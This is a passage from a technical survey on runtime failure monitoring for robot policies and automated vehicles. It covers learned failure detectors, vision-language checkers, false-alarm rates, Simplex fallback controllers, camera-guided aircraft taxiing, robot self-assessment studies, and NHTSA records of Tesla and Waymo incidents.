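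Both detectors assess only the current situation, but a gripper may be 2 cm to the side of a cup and nothing looks wrong until it closes. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a forecast. One network, trained on successful and failed runs, scores the current image. A second network takes the planned movement and predicts the internal description that the first will produce after the robot has carried it out. The same scoring step then rates this predicted description, and the system raises an alarm if either score is too high.

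Liu and colleagues compared their detector with the two earlier ones on four policies in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. The percentage is the average share of a failed run that had passed before the alarm, and a missed failure counts as 100%.

| Policy | Internal values | Unfamiliar images and indecision | Current image and forecast |
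|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.69, 64% | 0.81, 81% | 0.77, 33% |
| π₀ | 0.87, 38% | 0.87, 52% | 0.87, 40% |
| π₀.₅ | 0.67, 61% | 0.82, 49% | 0.79, 31% |
| Fast-WAM | 0.56, 72% | 0.60, 59% | 0.78, 59% |

No detector was the most accurate for every policy. The new detector gave much earlier warnings for OpenVLA and π₀.₅, and the other two did little better than chance for Fast-WAM. A detector that works for one policy may therefore be of little use for another.

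The forecast depends on the planned movement. When the researchers replaced the plan with one from another run of the same task, the forecast's balanced accuracy for OpenVLA fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

On a real robot, the combined detector's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. No other detector in the comparison did better on any of the three tasks. The real-robot policy takes 67 ms to choose a movement. Checking the current image took about 10 ms, and the forecast added 14 ms. The detector that uses many proposals from the policy took 225 ms in total because the policy has to generate all of them.

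Indecision can also be detected with less computation. These policies plan several movements, carry out some of them and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. A large difference between the plans where they overlap indicates indecision. *ActProbe* (2026) combines this difference with the size of the planned movements and concludes that the two signals are enough to detect failures.

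All these detectors learn what success or failure looks like from recorded runs. Those that use the policy's internal values also miss any distinction the policy has not learned, as did the monitor that could not tell images of dogs from the network's training images.

### Vision-language models as checkers

A policy can also fail without any sign of indecision. *SAFE* shows robots that miss an object and then move the empty gripper to where the object should go, as if they were holding it. The planned movements can be smooth and consistent even though a person watching would see at once that the task had failed.

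Without task-specific training, a vision-language model can check whether a robot is making progress. A program sends the model recent images and a description of the task, asks a question such as "Is the robot still making progress?", and converts the answer to yes or no. Engineers therefore don't have to program a measure of progress. They can also ask the model whether anything in the scene is odd.

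Both uses go back at least to 2024, when Sinha and colleagues published a method for detecting anomalies and replanning with large language models, and Agia and colleagues introduced a monitor called Sentinel. According to the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Sentinel compares successive plans to detect erratic behaviour and uses a vision-language model to detect a lack of progress in the video. Engineers need only some successful runs and a description of the task to set it up.

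In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues compared one such model, Qwen2-VL-2B, with embedding temporal logic on the five real-robot tasks described above. They asked the model whether the robot had completed each step. Its average F1 score was 0.390, against 0.813 for embedding temporal logic, and it agreed with the correct answer in 57% of cases, against 94%. The model had the higher F1 score on only one task, which had four steps (0.585 against 0.531), and there it got the order of the steps wrong.

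This result is weak evidence about the best models available at the end of 2026. Qwen2-VL-2B is a 2024 model with only about two billion parameters. It received only a description of each step, while the other monitor had reference images. The comparison also covered only five tasks.

Slowness is a more lasting problem. Römer and colleagues consider these checkers inherently slow and point out that they respond only after an error has become visible. If a model took 2 s to answer, the delay would matter little to a robot tidying a table, but the warehouse cart would travel 8 m, the full range of its obstacle sensor. Large models are therefore better suited to occasional questions about progress than to preventing collisions, and engineers need a faster check alongside them.

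The checker may also share the policy's blind spots, since it usually uses the same camera and, as *SAFE* notes, developers build vision-language-action models from pretrained vision-language models.

### How the checks compare

The results in the table come from different tasks and measures, so they do not rank the methods.

| Check | What it detects | Preparation | Result | Remaining difficulty |
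|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of sensors | disagreement about obstacles | list of faults, tolerances, labelled examples | found 67% of faults in obstacle lists; 85% of reports correct (2022) | objects that every sensor misses |
| Comparison of frames | sudden gaps and jumps | object detector, tracker, rules | about 0.5 ms for ten objects; detection rate not measured (2021) | errors that persist from frame to frame |
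| Distance to reference images | scenes that resemble a chosen example | reference images, encoder, labelled runs | F1 score of 0.81 on real recordings | scenes that differ in meaning but have similar embeddings |
| Estimated safety margins | violations of any rule in a family | thousands of runs with true positions | certified 85% of moments for one condition, including 32% of unsafe ones | estimating the margins from real camera images |
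| Policy's internal values | runs that resemble past failures | successful and failed runs | discriminability of 0.78 on new tasks | distinctions that the policy has not learned |
| Unfamiliar images and indecision | an uncertain policy in unfamiliar conditions | 10 to 50 successful runs per task | caught 91% of failures; flagged 35% of successes | confident mistakes |
| Current image and forecast | visible failures and risky plans | successful and failed runs | average balanced accuracy of 0.80 in simulation | failures unlike the recorded ones |
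| Vision-language model | lack of progress, odd scenes | description of the task | F1 score of 0.39 for a small model from 2024 | slow answers, blind spots shared with the policy |

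## From alarm to response: timing, fallback and experience in the field

An alarm from any of these checks prevents harm only if it comes while a safe action is still possible and a program or person then takes that action. False alarms also have to be rare, or people will learn to ignore the monitor. Engineers settle most of this before the system starts operating.

### What to specify for each condition

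The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, lists what engineers should specify for every condition they monitor. Here is the list with invented entries for the warehouse cart's brakes:

| What to specify | Warehouse cart |
|---|---|
| Assumption | full braking slows the cart by at least 2 m/s² |
| Signal and update rate | accelerometer, 100 readings per second, during a short test at the entrance to each aisle |
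| Threshold | average below 2 m/s² over 0.2 s |
| Response and deadline | slow to 3.5 m/s before entering the aisle |
| Authority | the shift supervisor confirms that the floor is dry before the cart returns to 4 m/s |

A single response may not suit every violation. At 3.5 m/s the cart can stop within its 8 m sensor range if the brakes deliver 1 m/s², but if the test shows only 0.5 m/s², it has to slow to about 2.5 m/s. The survey recommends scaling the response to the severity of the violation. Slight uncertainty may warrant a second look or a lower speed, while the loss of a critical sensor may warrant an immediate fallback.

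Engineers have to work out a safe final state for each task, because stopping isn't always safe. A robot lifting a patient should lower the patient before it stops, and a balancing robot may fall over if its motors stop.

The last row of the table matters because unclear authority can leave each party expecting the other to act. The monitor can also fail, for example by using old readings or losing its connection. If the accelerometer stops sending data, the cart should slow down as if the brakes had failed the test.

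### False alarms at 30 frames a second

A monitor that checks every camera image at 30 images a second makes 108,000 checks an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image would therefore produce 108 false alarms an hour, or about one every 33 seconds.

Engineers can make the monitor wait for several alarming images in a row. Five images take 0.17 s, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 2.5 m. If errors in successive images were independent, the probability of five false alarms in a row would be 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, which is about one such run per million years of driving.

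But successive images resemble each other, and glare that triggers a false alarm in one image is usually still there in the next. Suppose that after one false alarm, the next image also triggers one with probability 0.9. The 108 images that trigger false alarms each hour then come in about 11 bursts, averaging ten images each. A burst lasts at least five images with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the monitor still raises about seven false alarms an hour. Most of the drop from 108 to seven comes from counting each burst as one alarm.

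If a real hazard occurs once in 100 hours and the monitor always catches it, only about one alarm in 700 is correct. To make half of the alarms correct, the system would have to wait for 68 consecutive images that each raise an alarm. That takes 2.3 s, during which the car travels 34 m. A monitor that makes fewer errors, or a second source of evidence that glare does not affect, is therefore better than waiting.

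### How much time a response needs

The table shows the total distance the same car needs after the first alarming image, assuming braking at 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 s for an automatic system or 3 s for a driver who was not expecting to take over.

| | Automatic braking | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Five alarming images | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Reaction | 3 m | 45 m |
| Braking | 18.75 m | 18.75 m |
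| Total | about 24 m | about 66 m |

When fog limits the camera's view to 40 m, automatic braking can still prevent a collision with a stationary car, but the driver cannot. As with the cart's brakes, a warning helps only if it comes before any obstacle is in view, which in this case means when the driver enters the fog.

The survey therefore leaves fast physical hazards to automatic protection and gives people the decisions that allow more time, such as how to recover or whether to resume a task. A person who takes over needs to know what the system has detected, what it was doing, which actions are available and how much time remains.

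### Handing control to a simpler controller

In run-time assurance, a monitor can take control away from a component that nobody has been able to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design, the Simplex architecture:

- The main controller does the work. It may be a neural network, other complex software or a human pilot.
- A verified backup controller continuously computes a safe command.
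- A monitor watches for an imminent violation of the safety limits.
- A verified switch passes on the main controller's commands until the monitor triggers, then passes on the backup's.

The safety argument does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain a network without repeating the whole proof. But the monitor has to trigger while the backup can still succeed.

The cart's fallback could be full braking. At 4 m/s on a dry floor, the cart needs 4 m to stop, plus 0.4 m if switching to the fallback takes 0.1 s, so the monitor has to trigger at least 4.4 m before the obstacle. On the wet floor, where the brakes deliver only 1 m/s², that distance rises to 8.4 m, which is beyond the sensor's range. The fallback therefore also depends on the assumption that the brakes can slow the cart quickly enough, and a brake monitor can warn when this no longer holds.

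Fallbacks also interrupt the work. A monitor that triggers too early may keep the cart safe by making it stop in every aisle.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used simulator searches and retraining to remove several kinds of failure from Boeing's experimental network for steering an aircraft by camera. But such searches cannot show that no failures remain.

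Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a different approach, which accepts that the network may have defects and limits their consequences. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | adds up the velocities from the GPS receiver | first choice |
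| Computer vision | finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns | if GPS is unavailable or its error is larger |
| Inertial | adds up measured accelerations | if neither of the others is available |

The order makes sense because small errors grow when a program adds up measurements. After a minute, a constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s puts the estimated position off by 3 m, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² by 18 m. The system therefore uses the computer-vision estimate to correct the satellite monitor and starts the inertial monitor from the best estimate available.

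One program selects the monitor with the highest confidence. Another, the contingency manager, then chooses among the commands normal, slow and halt, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor's confidence time to rise, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway.

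A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. It helps the aircraft return to normal operation after a temporary intervention.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs meet them. It then tested the whole system with deliberately chosen, badly trained networks. One network, trained only on morning images, had to steer at 4 pm, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace, which worked on the project with two universities and a research institute, has published videos of the aircraft with and without the monitors.

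These demonstrations show that the design can work, but Cofer does not report how many runs, missed alarms or unnecessary stops there were. The demonstrations also involved a defect that the team had planted.

Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because satellites supply the position and stopping is usually safe. The monitor also only has to tell whether the aircraft is getting too close to the edge, not steer it well. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so the design for the project's next problem, avoiding other aircraft, includes a separate baseline program that computes avoidance manoeuvres.

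Boeing has also demonstrated automated taxiing with machine learning on a Cessna Caravan. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes the demonstration as part of a project with EASA to work out the regulatory requirements for such systems.

### What supervisors gain from a robot's self-assessment

When the fallback is a person, the alarm has to help that person decide whether to take over. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this online with 155 participants. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid and could switch between manual and automatic control at any time. In automatic mode, debris could push the robot off course, and running into a crater ended the task.

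Before some tasks, the robot displayed its confidence in reaching the goal, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". A program computed this report from 100 simulated runs for one group and picked it at random for another. Participants lost bonus points for every manual move and more for giving up or failing, so they had a reason to rely on the robot when it was likely to succeed.

Teams with computed reports failed significantly less often than teams without reports (p < 0.0001). But participants also gave up more often when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have become abandoned tasks. The statistical test also did not compare computed reports with random ones, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the reports' accuracy and how much from added caution.

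Participants' stated trust in the robot did not rise significantly. The reports are meant to match trust to the robot's ability, so this result does not necessarily count against them. An earlier study of difficult deliveries found a small rise in trust, which Israelsen and Ahmed similarly interpret as a sign that supervisors' expectations were reasonable.

A report given before the task becomes outdated if conditions change. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a robot that updates its report when its observations no longer fit its predictions:

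1. Before the task, the robot runs ten simulations, stores the predicted positions and reports its confidence in finishing within 60 s.
2. Every second, it compares its measured position with the prediction and computes a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed.
3. If the index falls below a threshold, the robot runs new simulations from its current position, including any obstacles it has seen, and reports the new result.

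If the robot's predicted distance is 10 m, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 m, and it has driven 12 m, the index is about 0.046. This is the probability of a result at least two standard deviations from the mean. With a threshold of 0.05, an index this low would trigger a new assessment.

The researchers tested the index in a simulator and on a real wheeled robot, with 20 runs per condition. The real robot drove over sandbags or met a cardboard box in its path. The index was significantly lower when the robot's model did not include these obstacles than when it included the sandbags.

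Higher thresholds triggered more assessments and made the reported confidence more accurate, but took more computing time. Each comparison took 0.003 s, while a new assessment took about 46 s on average, for a drive meant to last at most 60 s. The researchers did not count this computing time as driving time. A search robot can wait for the result, but the warehouse cart would travel 184 m in 46 s at full speed. It would have to slow down as soon as the comparison triggered a new assessment, then use the result to decide what to do next.

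In a related simulation, Conlon and colleagues let a program use such assessments to choose one of three delivery destinations, with 100 attempts per condition. Repeated assessment led to significantly more deliveries than a single assessment at the start when the obstacles moved during the trip, but the two did equally well when nothing changed.

No person took part in those deliveries. In the demonstration with the real robot, the study's first author was the supervisor and had to steer the robot around an unexpected obstacle. The 155 participants saw reports only before a task, so these studies do not show whether other supervisors would make better decisions if they received updates during a task.

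### Explanations from alignment checkers

In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich turn the results of alignment checkers into short texts, because a supervisor can't tell what to fix from a low probability of success alone. Each text lists the violated assumptions, the current probability of success, and what this probability would be if the status of a particular assumption changed. The program computes the last figure by changing that assumption's score and repeating the forecast.

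In one run, the simulated robot that arranges nine blocks had a success probability of about 0.05. According to the program's explanation, the probability would have been 0.75 if the robot had been able to grip the blocks it needed to place. A supervisor could respond by moving apart any blocks that were too close together. Some steps later, the probability rose to about 0.75, and the program now put it at 0.90 if the robot could also reach the blocks it needed to spread out.

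According to the paper, the probability rose because the assumption about gripping had become true. But the printed explanation for that moment still lists the assumption as violated. A supervisor who read it might try to fix a problem that no longer existed.

The "what if" figure should also be interpreted cautiously, because the program calculates it by changing a number in the forecast, whereas a supervisor moves physical blocks on the table. Moving one block may affect several assumptions at once or create a combination that never occurred in the training runs.

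The researchers trained the forecast on 47 runs and tested it on 19. It had a discriminability of 0.916 and an expected calibration error of 8.6%. Only the researchers judged the explanations, and they acknowledge that already knowing what names such as "hasPossession" meant gave them an advantage.

### Unsuitable conditions on the road

The draft global rules require an ODD description, which gives regulators a list of conditions to compare with those during an accident. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also investigates a system's failure to recognise unsuitable conditions as a possible safety defect.

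One such investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and needs a driver ready to intervene. When Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, it added a program to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash.

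Tesla began developing an update to this program in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation, which covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, to a more detailed stage.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away in San Antonio (The Washington Times, 2026), but nobody was hurt. A better flood detector would not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the hazard and needed a rule to stop.

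Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. In effect, Waymo narrowed the ODD so that the cars would depend less often on the faulty response.

A second Waymo recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), involved motorway construction zones. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted motorway driving again.

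Waymo attributes the May events to cars that did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June software update therefore addressed both problems. It also makes a car slow down when it detects a possible construction zone, which is a sensible response to an uncertain alarm.

Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars running the same software can make the same mistake in the same conditions.

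### What incident records can show about monitors

These records can show that a monitor failed and sometimes whether detection, warning or response was at fault. They do not give a missed-alarm rate, because a timely warning usually leaves no crash to report. Suppose a visibility monitor warned too late in nine dangerous situations. Its missed-alarm rate would be 9% if it warned in time in 91 others, but 0.09% if it warned in time in 9,991 others. The records do not count false alarms either.

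NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of failures for part of the period. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point out that redactions in the federal records further limit what the public can learn. A record that a system was active during a crash does not establish that it caused the crash.

A lack of recorded accidents is weak evidence of safety, since the system may have been used rarely or by cautious operators. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends logging near misses, unexpected stops and human corrections as well as accidents, with the software version and time of each event.

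In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* asked Tesla for some of the missing measurements. It asks which conditions FSD cannot recognise. For conditions that FSD can recognise and that make it hand control to the driver, it requests the time from when the obstruction first comes into view to its recognition, from recognition to the decision whether to stay engaged, from detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also requests the monthly mileage in each driving mode, with which NHTSA could calculate crashes per mile. To find the share of missed alarms, NHTSA would also need to know how often drivers met such conditions without crashing.
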